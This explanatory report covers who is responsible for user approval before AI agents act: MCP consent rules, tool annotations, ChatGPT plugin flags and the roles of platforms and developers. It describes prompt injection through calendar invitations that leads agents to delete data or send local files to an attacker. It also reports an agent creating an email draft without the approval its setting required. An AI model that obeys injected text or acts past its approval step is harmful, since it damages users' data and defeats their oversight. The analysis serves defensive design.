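# User approval before AI agents act or change data: how responsibility is divided between platforms and developers

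## The parties to an agent's action and the approval step

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act through tools, for example to send a message, buy a ticket or delete a file for a user. An approval step is a pause in which a person must accept a proposed action before it executes, usually by pressing a button in a dialog. It matters most for consequential actions, meaning those that change something outside the conversation. The step is fairly easy to build, but it is harder to decide who must build it, because an agent's action often passes through several companies' products before it takes effect.

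The host, or platform, is the product that runs the agent for the user, such as ChatGPT. An application developer builds their own product on a model, often with an agent framework (a software library or cloud service with ready-made parts for agents), and that product serves as the host. A tool developer writes the plugin or server that exposes operations to agents. The service is the system where the action takes effect, such as a mail provider, shop or calendar. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, Google runs a calendar and publishes the server that agents use to reach it.

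### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types: "Cancel my meetings tomorrow and write to the attendees." The host passes the sentence to the model along with a list of available tools. For Google's calendar there are eight, according to Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server*, among them list_events, delete_event and respond_to_event. (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.)

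The model cannot access the calendar directly. It returns a tool call, which names an operation and gives its arguments, and only the application runs the code. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps: the application sends the model a request with the tools, receives a tool call, runs code with the arguments, sends the result back, and gets either a final answer or more calls. In the calendar case, the model would probably first propose list_events, which only reads, and then one delete_event call for each meeting it found. It can propose several calls in a single turn.

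A request to "cancel my next meeting" can call for either of two tools, and the model has to choose between them. Google's *MCP Reference* says delete_event covers requests to delete a particular event, but it gives "cancel my next meeting" as an example for respond_to_event, the tool for accepting and declining invitations. Declining is right for a guest, but an organizer who wants to cancel the meeting for everyone needs delete_event.

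The host now holds the proposed calls, and nothing outside it has changed yet. If its code allows them, it sends them to the tool developer's server, which Google's *MCP Reference* describes as a proxy that translates between an external service and the AI application. The server turns delete_event into the calendar's delete request. According to Google's *Events*, that request contains a calendar identifier, an event identifier and an optional setting for which guests are notified. The calendar deletes the event and sends back an empty reply.

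An agent needs a second tool to write to the attendees, and probably a second server and service. But the calendar may also email them itself. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* gives "ALL" as the default notification level when an agent updates an event. If the model leaves that argument out, the attendees still get an email, and a dialog that lists only the model's arguments will not show this to the user.

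Somebody could ask the user for approval at nearly every point on this path, but with very different information to put in the question:

| Point on the path | Information available there | What is missing | What can stop there |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The intent | The exact calls, unless someone shows them | The whole task, if someone asks in time |
| Model | The request and any content read so far | Control over execution | Nothing by force; the model can return a question instead of a call |
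| Host or application | The conversation and the exact arguments | The real effect, beyond the tool developer's description | Any call, before it leaves |
| Tool developer's server | The arguments and their translation into the service's request | The conversation | Any call that goes through this server |
| Service | The event, its guests, what it can restore | The intent, and often whether a person or an agent chose the action | Any request against its own data |

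No single party has the intent, the arguments and the effect, though a useful approval question needs all three. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of thirty experts held in Valencia that March. They hold that effective human oversight requires the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating problems and putting them right. This is expert judgement, not measurement, but it fits the calendar case well. The host has the power to intervene, but it may receive only a request to delete "event123", and it must look up the event's title and guests before the user can understand the question. The calendar holds those details but doesn't receive the user's original request.

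Google has taken on part of the approval step. Developers who connect an agent on a user's behalf must register the software as an "AI-powered agent", which lets the service identify the type of caller. For sensitive tool calls, Google's servers also return a form asking for human confirmation. The host must still show that form to a person, so the service cannot obtain confirmation on its own.

### Authorization, instruction and approval step

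People often speak of an agent having "permission" to delete something. The word can mean any of three arrangements, which give very different protection.

Authorization is the technical permission that lets software reach a service. When the user connects the calendar, the service issues an access token, whose scopes determine which operations it allows. According to Google, a delete request to Google Calendar needs at least one of four scopes. The setup guide for the agent server tells developers to add three others, which cover only reading calendars, events and free or busy times. A token with just those three cannot be used to delete a meeting, whatever the model proposes. If the token has a broader scope, the agent can use it to delete every meeting, though the user may have granted that scope months ago while connecting an account and the token contains no information about tomorrow's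 meetings.

Scopes are also coarse. According to the directory entry for Glama's *Google Calendar*, a server for agents, the developer removed the update and delete tools because Google offers no scope that allows creating events but prevents deleting them. This works, but it leaves the assistant able to add events and unable to change or delete them.

An instruction is text that the model reads. The user may type "ask me first", or a developer may write something similar into a tool's description. For example, the description of Glama's *cal_delete_event* includes "Requires user confirmation before calling", and an annotation (a label from the tool developer) marks the tool as destructive. Such an instruction may well work most of the time, but it does not block any action by itself. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems for user permissions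 and lists no known enforcement mechanism where a system relies on the agent's best-effort compliance.

An instruction to ask before acting can fail when the agent reads hostile text. Anyone who can send the user an invitation can put text into the calendar, and that text may contain instructions that the model mistakes for the user's (prompt injection). Google warns that such inputs can let an attacker modify, steal or delete data. If the user has told the model to ask first and the attacker's text tells it to delete without asking, the model may follow the attacker's instruction.

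An approval step in code applies no matter which text the model follows. The host receives the delete_event call, shows it to the user, and runs it only after the user clicks to approve. Hidden text can still change what the model proposes, and a hurried user can still accept it. A tool developer can also build in a pause. Glama's *Google Workspace MCP Server* advertises a "Two-Turn Delete Flow", in which the first attempt to delete an event returns a preview and only a second attempt deletes it. This does not amount to user approval if the server accepts the second attempt from the model with no sign that a person saw the preview, because the model is then confirming its own proposal.

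### What can be undone

The two halves of the user's request differ in whether the agent can undo them, which matters a great deal for approval. The agent can recreate a deleted meeting, but it cannot recall an email once the attendees have read it and made other plans.

Even the deletion is more permanent on some services than on others. Nylas is an interface to several calendar providers. Qodex's *Delete an Event*, a third-party copy of the Nylas reference, notes that deleted Google events remain readable for some time, whereas Microsoft deletes events at once. A readable event has not been restored, but its details can be used to recreate the meeting. On Microsoft accounts, the caller also cannot switch off the notices to participants. Because the same tool call can be more or less permanent depending on the provider, a tool developer who gives it one label for all providers will mislabel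 it for some.

How easily an action can be reversed is a rough guide to how much of the user's attention it should take. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues suggest a ledger of the agent's actions as a lighter alternative to approval, and add that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), part of Amazon Web Services' design guidance, applies much the same idea to dialogs. A routine tool call gets a simple permission prompt. A single consequential action gets an explicit choice to approve or reject, and an irreversible one also requires the user to type a confirmation or read a warning that lists what will be lost. One example dialog shows that the user can roll back a software release for 24 hours. Another includes a warning that live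 services still use two of the three databases the agent is asking to delete. If the user never answers, the request expires and the action does not run.

An approval step doesn't help if the system asks too often. Shavit and colleagues worried that users who must approve many actions quickly would become a "rubber stamp".

Stopping an agent partway through a task creates a separate problem. Shavit and colleagues describe a user who shuts down an agent while it is arranging a meeting for five people, after it has already sent two invitations. They propose that the agent prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells those two people the meeting may not happen. In the cancellation case, a host that asks about each call separately can leave the user in a similar position, with the meetings cancelled and nobody informed. Asking once about the whole plan avoids this, provided the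 host then ensures that the agent follows the plan the user saw.

### One policy for everybody, or one for each user

A host also needs a rule for when to ask. Michael and Roesner distinguish product-level policies, which apply to every user of an agent, from user-level ones. Their example of a product-level policy is a rule that blocks passport details from going to any website except those of recognized airlines. This rule doesn't suit a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, or someone who never wants an agent to share a passport.

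A person with four meetings a week may want to see every calendar deletion, while an executive's assistant who moves thirty meetings a day will want a standing rule, a permission set in advance for a whole class of actions. Cloudscape offers such rules in the dialog, where the user can allow a tool this time, for this chat, or always. Choosing "always" is both convenient and risky because the user approves deletions they have not yet seen. Users need to be able to change or revoke such a permission later, but only six of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey clearly let them do so.

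Product-level and user-level policy are less separate in practice than this suggests, because the host decides which choices the user gets. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission setting covered, and they found no way to turn this off. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, which a user would reasonably have believed provided an approval step. With that setting selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the call marked as not requiring approval. The researchers conclude that a model was sometimes deciding in the user's place (automatic review) without notifying the user. They could not see inside either product, and companies change these settings often.

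### The division of roles in 2023

Shavit and colleagues also made an early attempt to divide responsibility for AI agents among three main parties. The model developer trains the model and so broadly sets its capabilities and behaviour. The system deployer builds and operates the larger system, which includes writing the standing instructions, routing the model's calls to tools and providing the interface. The user starts the agent and gives it goals. Shavit and colleagues assign responsibility for approval mainly to the deployer, who should make sure that users have enough context to understand what they are accepting.

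The paper's opening example shows why roles alone do not determine who is responsible. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have barred the agent from making purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent before selling. Each can therefore blame the others. The paper argues that at least one person or organization should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and that society should agree on baseline practices so that people can tell who failed to follow them. It explicitly does not prescribe how to divide liability, which may depend on how the agent is used. For a diagnostic agent, more may fall on the doctor who uses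 it in a hospital, and more on the developer when it is a consumer app.

The scheme is valuable as history but too coarse for the calendar request. The tool developer and the service have no main role in it and appear only as third parties with which the agent interacts. The maker of an agent framework does not appear separately. The biggest difficulty is that the paper treats OpenAI and the application developer as joint system deployers when it describes a scheduling assistant built on OpenAI's infrastructure. A footnote then excludes from the paper's scope how parties in a shared role should split their duties, which is the same question as how to divide responsibility between platform and developer. More than two years later, Jenkins and colleagues still call for research on which actor in such a chain controls which decision, and when the duty to intervene passes from one to another.

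Deleting tomorrow's meetings involves four responsibilities. Someone must identify delete_event as a consequential action, which could be the tool developer who wrote it or the host that runs it. Someone must pause the call until it is approved or refused. Someone must make that decision, and that may be the user, an administrator who set a rule for the whole company, or another model. Finally, someone bears the loss if nobody asked for approval, or if the user pressed "Allow" on a prompt that identified the meeting only as "event123".

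## The Model Context Protocol: consent left to the host

The calendar request was sent over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's written rules fairly plainly assign one of the four responsibilities to the host, which should ask the user before it runs a tool. However, the rule is worded more strongly on some pages than on others, and the protocol has no way to make a host follow it.

Because MCP is a common standard, a tool developer can write one server and offer it to every compatible host. The Model Context Protocol overview defines a client as a connector inside the host that exchanges messages with the server. Much of the documentation, however, uses "client" loosely for the whole application, so in practice the duties it places on clients fall on whoever builds the host.

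Anthropic developed MCP and in December 2025 gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new body at the Linux Foundation to which Block and OpenAI also contributed projects. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement, the foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep full control of its technical direction. In April 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) team made Den Delimarsky of Anthropic a lead maintainer and added Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services as a core maintainer. Outsiders can propose changes through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), but under the Model Context Protocol guidelines, a proposal enters the formal process only once a working group or the core maintainers agree to sponsor it.

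The wording of these rules affects a lot of software. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the main MCP libraries. Automated builds probably account for many of those, so the figure shows that the libraries are widely used but not how many users they have.

### What the rules require

The current revision of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Its statements about consent are in the overview, for which this report uses a draft from two weeks before the release, and on the *Tools* page.

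| Passage | Calls it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Overview, on tool safety | Any tool | Hosts "must" obtain explicit user consent first |
| Overview, on implementation | All of its principles | Implementors SHOULD build robust consent flows; MCP itself cannot enforce the principles |
| Tools page, on user interaction | All tool calls | A human SHOULD be able to deny them, but the protocol mandates no particular way of interacting |
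| Tools page, same passage | "Operations" | Applications SHOULD present confirmation prompts |
| Tools page, on security | "Sensitive operations" | Clients SHOULD ask for confirmation |

The overview gives words such as MUST and SHOULD their standardized meaning only when capitalized, and its strictest sentence on consent uses a lowercase "must". Read literally, that sentence imposes no requirement. A capitalized SHOULD is a recommendation that a developer may depart from for good reason, after weighing the consequences. A host that runs every tool without asking can therefore still claim to conform to MCP, although it plainly ignores what the maintainers intended. The tools page sets firmer requirements for servers, which MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs.

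The set of calls that need consent also shrinks from row to row. Under the overview, even list_events needs consent. Under the security passage, list_events probably doesn't and delete_event presumably does, but the tools page doesn't define "sensitive". The overview also leaves unclear whether users must consent to each call or only once to the tool. It adds that users should understand what a tool does before authorizing its use, which could describe a single decision when the user connects the server. A host that asks once, at installation, and a host that asks before every deletion can therefore both claim to follow the text.

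The maintainers are right that the protocol can't enforce any of this. An MCP tool call contains the tool's name, its arguments, and some data about the host and protocol version. None of these standard fields records whether a person approved the call, and even if one did, the host would fill it in.

This division has been part of MCP from the start. The first MCP overview, written before annotations existed, contained the sentence about explicit consent before any tool call, and so did the November 2025 overview. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official list of differences between the November and July versions, includes no change to user consent for tool calls or to the annotations. The draft overview does omit an earlier requirement that users approve "sampling", in which a server requests generated text from the host's model. The July revision deprecates sampling,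 though the feature will keep working for at least a year.

### How a server can put its own question

The bigger change in July concerns elicitation, MCP's term for a server's own request for input from the user. Suppose the host sends a delete_event call for a meeting with thirty guests. The server can delay the deletion and reply that input is required, with a message for the user and a description of a form. The host displays the form, and the user accepts, declines or dismisses it. The host then sends the original call again with the user's answer, and the server deletes the meeting only if the answer allows it.

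Earlier revisions let a server do this by sending a request to the host over a connection that both sides kept open, which didn't suit servers that keep no memory between requests. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, said in the Model Context Protocol announcement that this was why his company had not supported elicitation. He named two uses for it: confirming the cost of a new project before creating it, and confirming a query that would delete data. He was describing a partner's plans on release day, not a working feature.

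The advantage is that the server can put the meeting's title and guests into the question. But the host replies with the word "accept", and nothing shows the server that a person chose it. A host built to run unattended could return "accept" every time. MCP also lets a server send the user to the server's own web page to confirm. This makes a false confirmation harder, though an agent that controls the user's browser might be able to press the confirmation button.

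### The four annotations and their defaults

To avoid asking the user about every call, a host needs information about what each tool does. Since March 2025, MCP has provided optional annotations for this purpose in the tool's definition. The definitions below come from *v2026_07_28*, MCP's reference for its official Python library. The suggested uses come from *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post the MCP maintainers published in March 2026.

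| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a host can do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the approval step |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds | true | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
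| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with an open range of outside entities, as a web search does | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

The defaults for unlabeled tools are the most cautious ones. If a developer labels nothing, a cautious host has to treat list_events as a tool that might destroy data, do further damage when repeated, and return text written by strangers. The host therefore asks before the call, warns the user, doesn't retry automatically, and treats the result as untrusted. It does the same for delete_event. Users then see the same warning for reading a calendar as for deleting events from it, which can teach them to click through warnings.

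Developers can also easily miss the cautious default in code. The Python library's generated data types represent a missing annotation as None instead of its default value, and Python treats None as false in a simple test. A host developer who checks only whether destructiveHint is true could therefore skip approval for every unlabelled tool, so the host's code has to apply the default explicitly. The maintainers report that many servers ship without annotations and that hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, but they give no counts for either.

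If the developer marks list_events as read-only, the destructive and idempotent hints no longer apply, because they cover only tools that change something. A host that trusts the server can run the call without asking the user. The open-world hint still matters because invitations could contain prompt injections.

Reading data can also cause harm, though. A web search for a patient's name and diagnosis modifies nothing, but it discloses both to the search provider. The Model Context Protocol's tools page recommends showing a tool's inputs to the user before calling the server, to prevent such leaks. A host that skips the approval step for all read-only tools loses the obvious opportunity to show those inputs.

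Before running a tool marked destructive, such as delete_event, the host should show the user the arguments and wait for approval. The developer could reasonably mark the same tool idempotent too, because deleting a meeting a second time doesn't change the calendar any further. The host could then repeat an approved call after a network failure, but the idempotent marking doesn't make the first deletion any safer.

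The hardest tools to handle are those that are neither read-only nor destructive. A tool that sends email only adds a message, so its developer can set destructiveHint to false, as the maintainers advise for additive operations. But sending an email is consequential and can't be undone. A host that asked for approval only for destructive tools would let an agent email the whole company without approval. It is safer for the host to ask before using any tool that isn't reliably read-only, and to use destructiveHint only to decide how strong the warning should be.

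A fixed label also has to cover every use of a tool. One example on the tools page is execute_sql, which runs whatever database query the model writes, whether it counts customers or deletes them. To label the tool accurately, a developer has to mark it destructive, so the host asks the user to approve harmless queries too. Supabase's plan to have the server ask for approval of queries that would delete data works better here, because the server can examine the query itself.

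### Why the label that saves a prompt needs trust

The developer of a malicious server can set readOnlyHint to true on a tool that deletes files. MCP's reviewers raised this problem while the annotations were still a proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but asked what they should do with it if they couldn't. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title, and especially those that describe what a tool does.

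If a host wrongly treats a tool as destructive, the user gets an unnecessary prompt, but if it wrongly treats a tool as read-only, the user gets no prompt and may lose files. Someone who mislabels a tool on purpose gains only from the second mistake. A host can therefore safely accept a label from anyone if it adds an approval step, but it needs grounds for relying on a label that removes one. The maintainers say much the same in their March post, where they call readOnlyHint from an untrusted server not actionable.

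Under the compromise they reached, every annotation is a hint, hosts must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each host decides how much weight to give them. The tools page uses a capitalized MUST for the rule about trust, which makes it stronger than anything there about asking the user. A strict host that ignores an untrusted server's annotations falls back on the defaults and treats all of that server's tools as potentially destructive, which is close to what Hosmer wanted.

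The compromise does not settle which servers to trust, and the tools page provides no test. According to the maintainers, most hosts treat installation as the sign of trust and distinguish no further. They therefore trust a company's own calendar server and a stranger's download equally. This leaves the hardest judgement to the user, who has probably never seen the annotations. A check at installation can also become outdated, because a server's list of tools may change. A host that relies on labels it reviewed once needs to check them again when they change.

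Trusting developers to act in good faith also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, such as giving a single label to a deletion tool that works differently on Google and Microsoft accounts.

### Tools that are risky only together

Even accurate labels describe only one tool at a time, but some of the worst outcomes involve several tools used together. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The maintainers cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious Google Calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer.

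This is the same prompt injection as in the calendar case, with one more tool. If the model follows the instructions in the invitation, it calls the code tool, which can open local files and send them to the attacker. The calendar tool itself only reads data, so its read-only label is accurate. The maintainers add that an agent with unrestricted power to run commands has this vulnerability even without MCP. MCP makes it easier to assemble such a combination of tools, since users routinely connect servers from several developers in one session.

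The maintainers quote a rule for hosts that a reader of Willison's newsletter suggested. Once the agent has read untrusted content, the host marks the session as tainted. From then on, the host blocks any action that could send data out or requires a person to explicitly approve it.

Under this rule, the host would have to ask before sending the emails in the earlier request to cancel tomorrow's meetings and write to the attendees. The request is innocent, but it has all three ingredients because the calendar is private, the invitations contain other people's text, and the emails go out. Asking seems to me the right default only if the host shows the recipients and the text when it asks, because the user has to tell the message they wanted from one an attacker wanted.

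The existing annotations don't give a host enough information to apply this rule. None of them marks private data, and openWorldHint covers both reading from strangers and sending to them. A developer blog about the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a community discussion from March about three further hints that would fill these gaps. One would mark tools that handle sensitive data, and another would mark those that can send data out of the system. The third would separate reversible effects, such as moving a file to the trash, from permanent ones.

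Even with better labels, the host would still have to handle consent, because only the host has access to the whole session. The developer of the calendar server can't know that the user has also connected a code tool, and the mail provider can't know what the agent read a minute earlier.

### Hints and contracts

The maintainers distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. If a proposed annotation is valuable only when it is true, they want the authorization layer, the connection, or the environment the tool runs in to provide the guarantee instead. For example, to guarantee that a tool can't send data out, a company should restrict its network access or run it in a sandbox (an isolated environment).

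In the calendar case, the access token's scope still applies if the server's developer lies, while readOnlyHint is only a hint that helps a host decide whether to interrupt the user. If the host decides wrongly, the token limits the damage.

By this standard, readOnlyHint is a borderline case, because its main use is to skip an approval step, which is safe only if the label is true. The maintainers recommend using it for convenience with trusted servers and relying on controls that don't depend on anyone's honesty for guarantees. This is sensible advice for a company with a security team, but less helpful to someone at home who has installed a server with full access to their mail and may have no other control left than the approval step.

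Hosts use annotations mostly to decide when to show a confirmation prompt. As of March 2026, the maintainers knew of no host that showed the annotations in the prompt or let users filter tools by them. The closest feature they found was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had switched on. The maintainers also report that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations than MCP has.

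### The proposals for new annotations

The March post listed five open proposals. By mid-July, the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, the founding document of an interest group on the subject, listed only two of them as active.

| Proposal | Subject | Status in March 2026 | In the group's list, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913 | Trust and sensitivity | Draft | Draft |
| SEP-1984 | Broader set for governance and user experience | Draft | Draft |
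| SEP-1561 | unsafeOutputHint | Proposal | Absent |
| SEP-1560 | secretHint | Proposal | Absent |
| SEP-1487 | trustedHint | Proposal | Absent |

"Draft" is an early stage. The Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* index defines a draft as a proposal that has a sponsor and is under informal review. In May the index listed 32 final and four accepted proposals. None of these was about new tool annotations, so the July revision kept the same four hints.

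SEP-1913 may have the best prospects, since staff of GitHub and OpenAI wrote it together after finding gaps in MCP while using it themselves. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected early to SEP-1984 because he couldn't see how a host would behave differently on receiving the new labels. The maintainers now ask this question first about any proposal. They also suggest that developers first try an idea in a private metadata field. This works where one organization runs both host and server, but other hosts will ignore a field they don't recognize.

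The interest group dates from 20 April 2026. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI facilitate it. It can recommend changes to the specification but can't make them. In July, its charter still listed the meeting schedule as "TBD". Besides the two surviving drafts, its agenda includes SEP-1862, on checks before a tool runs, and SEP-2417, on model preferences. The group is also considering labels that change from one call to the next, which could solve the execute_sql problem. It lists how annotations relate to human approval as an open question.

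In the meantime, a host that needs more reliable labels has to get them outside the protocol. It can classify tools itself, as an experimental MCP proxy does, or require annotations for entry, as OpenAI does for its plugin directory.

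## ChatGPT plugins: developers label, the platform asks

OpenAI runs ChatGPT, the host, and decides which tools enter its public directory, so it can require labels that MCP leaves optional. Since 2023, it has tried several ways of dividing responsibility for user approval with tool developers. At first it seems to have expected plugins to ask for approval themselves, and it removed one that didn't. It later gave developers a flag that controlled how often ChatGPT would ask. Now it reviews developers' labels but decides itself whether ChatGPT prompts the user.

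### The first plugins

In 2023, a plugin was a web service that ChatGPT could call, plus a short file describing it. OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, said that plugins would let models perform "safe, constrained actions" at a user's explicit request. Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable were among the first partners, so bookings and orders were part of the plan from the beginning. The sample description file has fields for the plugin's name, web interface, login method and contact address, but none for marking an action as risky.

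Accounts from 2023 differ on whether the platform or the plugin had to ask users for confirmation. *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*, a critical post from June 2023, lists user confirmation before any POST request (a web request that usually sends or changes data) among the safeguards OpenAI claimed for plugins. But in *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*, Dariel asked OpenAI's developer forum about a rejection. Another member replied with a list of likely criteria, including that the plugin itself "enforces user confirmation before taking an action". That member didn't work for OpenAI, but the company seems to have applied such a rule. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* reports that OpenAI withdrew a plugin for not requiring confirmation, and expresses hope that the company will add protection at the platform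 level.

OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), published in June, introduced the tool calls that agents now depend on. OpenAI advised developers building their own applications to add confirmation steps before actions with real-world impact, such as sending an email, but did not require them to. The critical post objected that none of the plugin safeguards applied to these applications.

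### The consequential flag

OpenAI closed the first plugin store in the spring of 2024 and directed users to GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT that almost anyone could build from instructions and files. ZDNET's *ChatGPT Plugins are being replaced by GPTs* reports just over 1,000 plugins at their peak, compared with hundreds of thousands of GPTs. Checking that each GPT's creator had written a proper approval step would have been very hard.

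A creator could connect a GPT to an outside service through "actions", by supplying a machine-readable list of the service's operations. To any operation on that list the creator could add a line called x-openai-isConsequential. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* give its effects:

| Value of the flag | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|
| true | Asks before every run and offers no "always allow" button |
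| false | Offers an "always allow" button |
| missing, on a GET operation | The same as false |
| missing, on any other operation | The same as true |

Web services normally use GET requests to read data and POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests to create, change or remove it. The default works only as well as the service follows this convention. If a search sends its criteria by POST, ChatGPT will still request approval every time, even though the search changes nothing. A GET request that changes data is a worse problem. If an old booking system cancels reservations through a GET link, the user gets the "always allow" button and can approve all future cancellations with one click.

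Setting the flag to false lets the user choose "always allow", and the prompt keeps appearing until they do. The developer therefore decides only whether the user can turn the prompt off. This division is reasonable if the label is accurate, but the production notes describe no check on its accuracy, and a developer could set the flag to false for a payment.

The same notes discourage developers from scripting their own approval questions. One of their bad examples is a description that tells the model to offer to add a task and wait for the user to say "yes". OpenAI's stated reason is that descriptions shouldn't prescribe when the model uses an action. In practice, the advice also leaves approval to ChatGPT's own dialog.

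Microsoft uses the same flag, with OpenAI's name still in it, for plugins that developers add to custom agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot shows the user the data it is about to send and lets them allow or decline. It normally offers "Always allow" only for GET operations, but developers can add the option to other operations or remove it from GET operations. Microsoft advises developers to set the flag to true for any action with side effects in the external system. A few lines later, its sample code contradicts this advice by setting the flag to false on an operation that creates a reminder. The sample is probably there just to show the syntax, and an unwanted reminder does little harm.

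Microsoft also lets the developer write the confirmation text. If the developer doesn't, Copilot uses the function's description, which the developer also wrote. The developer therefore controls both the wording of the question and whether the user can turn it off. Copilot shows the user the data to be sent, which is their main protection against a misleading question, provided they can understand the data.

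### Why developers want fewer prompts

Forum discussions of the flag are mostly about how to get rid of prompts. In *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, a developer had selected "Always Allow" in the privacy settings and still had to confirm every time the GPT sent data out. Others added that the prompts made voice chat unusable. One of them then found that setting the flag to false solved the problem, another confirmed that this worked on a POST request, and a third called it a "game changer". Nobody in the thread discussed whether the operation had consequences, which is what the flag is supposed to record.

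The developers' complaints about approval prompts have merit. *API permissions asked every time for GPT action* comes from a developer whose GPT fetched the latest news and showed users "Allow this?" on every call. Fetching headlines changes nothing, so the prompt protects users from very little and makes the tool tiresome. Approval is also a problem in voice conversations, and OpenAI still hasn't fully solved it. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* tells people using voice to approve actions with the on-screen controls, which doesn't help someone who is driving or cooking. Some users agree with the developers. Wojciech (2025), in *Zapier AI Actions in ChatGPT*, complained that having to confirm every action made the tool a "little unproductive".

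Developers have a conflict of interest because they benefit from a smoother tool, while users are usually the first to bear the loss from a wrong action. The label also applies to everyone who uses the GPT, including people who would rather be asked. Even an honest developer can mislabel an operation after testing the tool all day, finding the prompt annoying, and learning from a forum that one line removes it.

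A handful of posts from people with a complaint can't show how often developers mislabelled anything, and I know of no count. One participant proposed a better remedy than relabelling, which was to ask the user once at the start of a conversation. This would suit the news tool but not a payment tool, because there is no amount to approve when the conversation starts.

### From GPTs to the present directory

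In December 2025, OpenAI began accepting a new kind of extension, which it then called apps. TechBriefly's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT app submissions* (2025) reported that developers had to supply details of their MCP connection and undergo a review. The directory now lists plugins again, though they have little in common with the 2023 plugins besides the name. A plugin can now contain written procedures called skills, a connection to an MCP server, or both.

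OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati* (2026), people with personal accounts could no longer create them by September 2026. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date. Workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and those with an approved deferral have until 11 February 2027.

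Instructions and files can move to a plugin, but custom actions and their consequential flags don't transfer automatically. Il Sole 24 Ore adds that developers will often have to rebuild the actions with supported connectors or MCP servers. A developer who set the flag to false to please voice users therefore has to label the operation again under stricter rules.

Creators can also share a migrated GPT outside the directory. enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026), which reports on OpenAI's notice to users, explains that instead of submitting the GPT for publication, they can download it as a ZIP file and send it directly to people, who then upload it themselves. The rules below are for published plugins, so someone who installs a plugin from a colleague's ZIP file shouldn't assume that OpenAI has checked its labels.

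### Three labels and a review

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require every tool to explicitly set three of MCP's four annotations (readOnlyHint, destructiveHint and openWorldHint) to true or false. This solves the problem of missing labels, at least within the directory. The guidelines don't require the fourth annotation, idempotentHint.

OpenAI also defines "destructive" more broadly than MCP, under which an email tool can count as non-destructive. OpenAI asks developers to set destructiveHint to true for irreversible sends and transactions, as well as for deletion, overwriting, cancellation and the removal of access. Being able to undo an action doesn't by itself justify setting the label to false, so a developer can't label a tool that moves files to a recycle bin as non-destructive just because someone might restore them. This is sensible, since a user who doesn't notice the deletion won't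 restore the files.

OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* extend the label to tools that can do irreversible harm, even if only in some modes, through a default setting, or as an indirect side effect. This would probably cover the silent email to a cancelled meeting's guests. The guidelines also forbid a generic tool that runs operations OpenAI hasn't seen individually, so a developer can't combine search and deletion in one tool and label it harmless.

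The third label is less clear. In an earlier wording, OpenAI put tools that interact with external systems and accounts in the same group as tools that post publicly. Under the present guidelines, connectivity alone doesn't determine the label's value, and developers may set it to false for a tool confined to a private account or a fixed catalogue.

Only verified people and organizations can submit a plugin. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the developer uploads a package, connects the server, and waits for automated checks of the tools. If the plugin has a server, the developer must then give a review team a test account, a video, five test cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it shouldn't. If the developer thinks an automated finding about a tool is wrong, they can appeal to the review team. The guidelines no longer require a written justification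 for each label, although the server requirements still mention one. Under the guidelines, a justification can't override a label, so a developer who describes a tool as "functionally read-only" while its server labels it otherwise has to correct the server.

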